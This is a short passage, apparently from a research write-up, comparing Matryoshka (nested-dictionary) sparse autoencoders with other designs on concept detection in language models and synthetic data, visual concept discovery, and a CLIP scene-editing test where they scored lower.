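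The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders only partly carried over to other data. They did well at detecting concepts in language models and in the synthetic data, and the visual discovery study found higher coverage with nested dictionaries than with a basic autoencoder. But in the edit test on scenes with CLIP, they scored lower overall than the other three designs.
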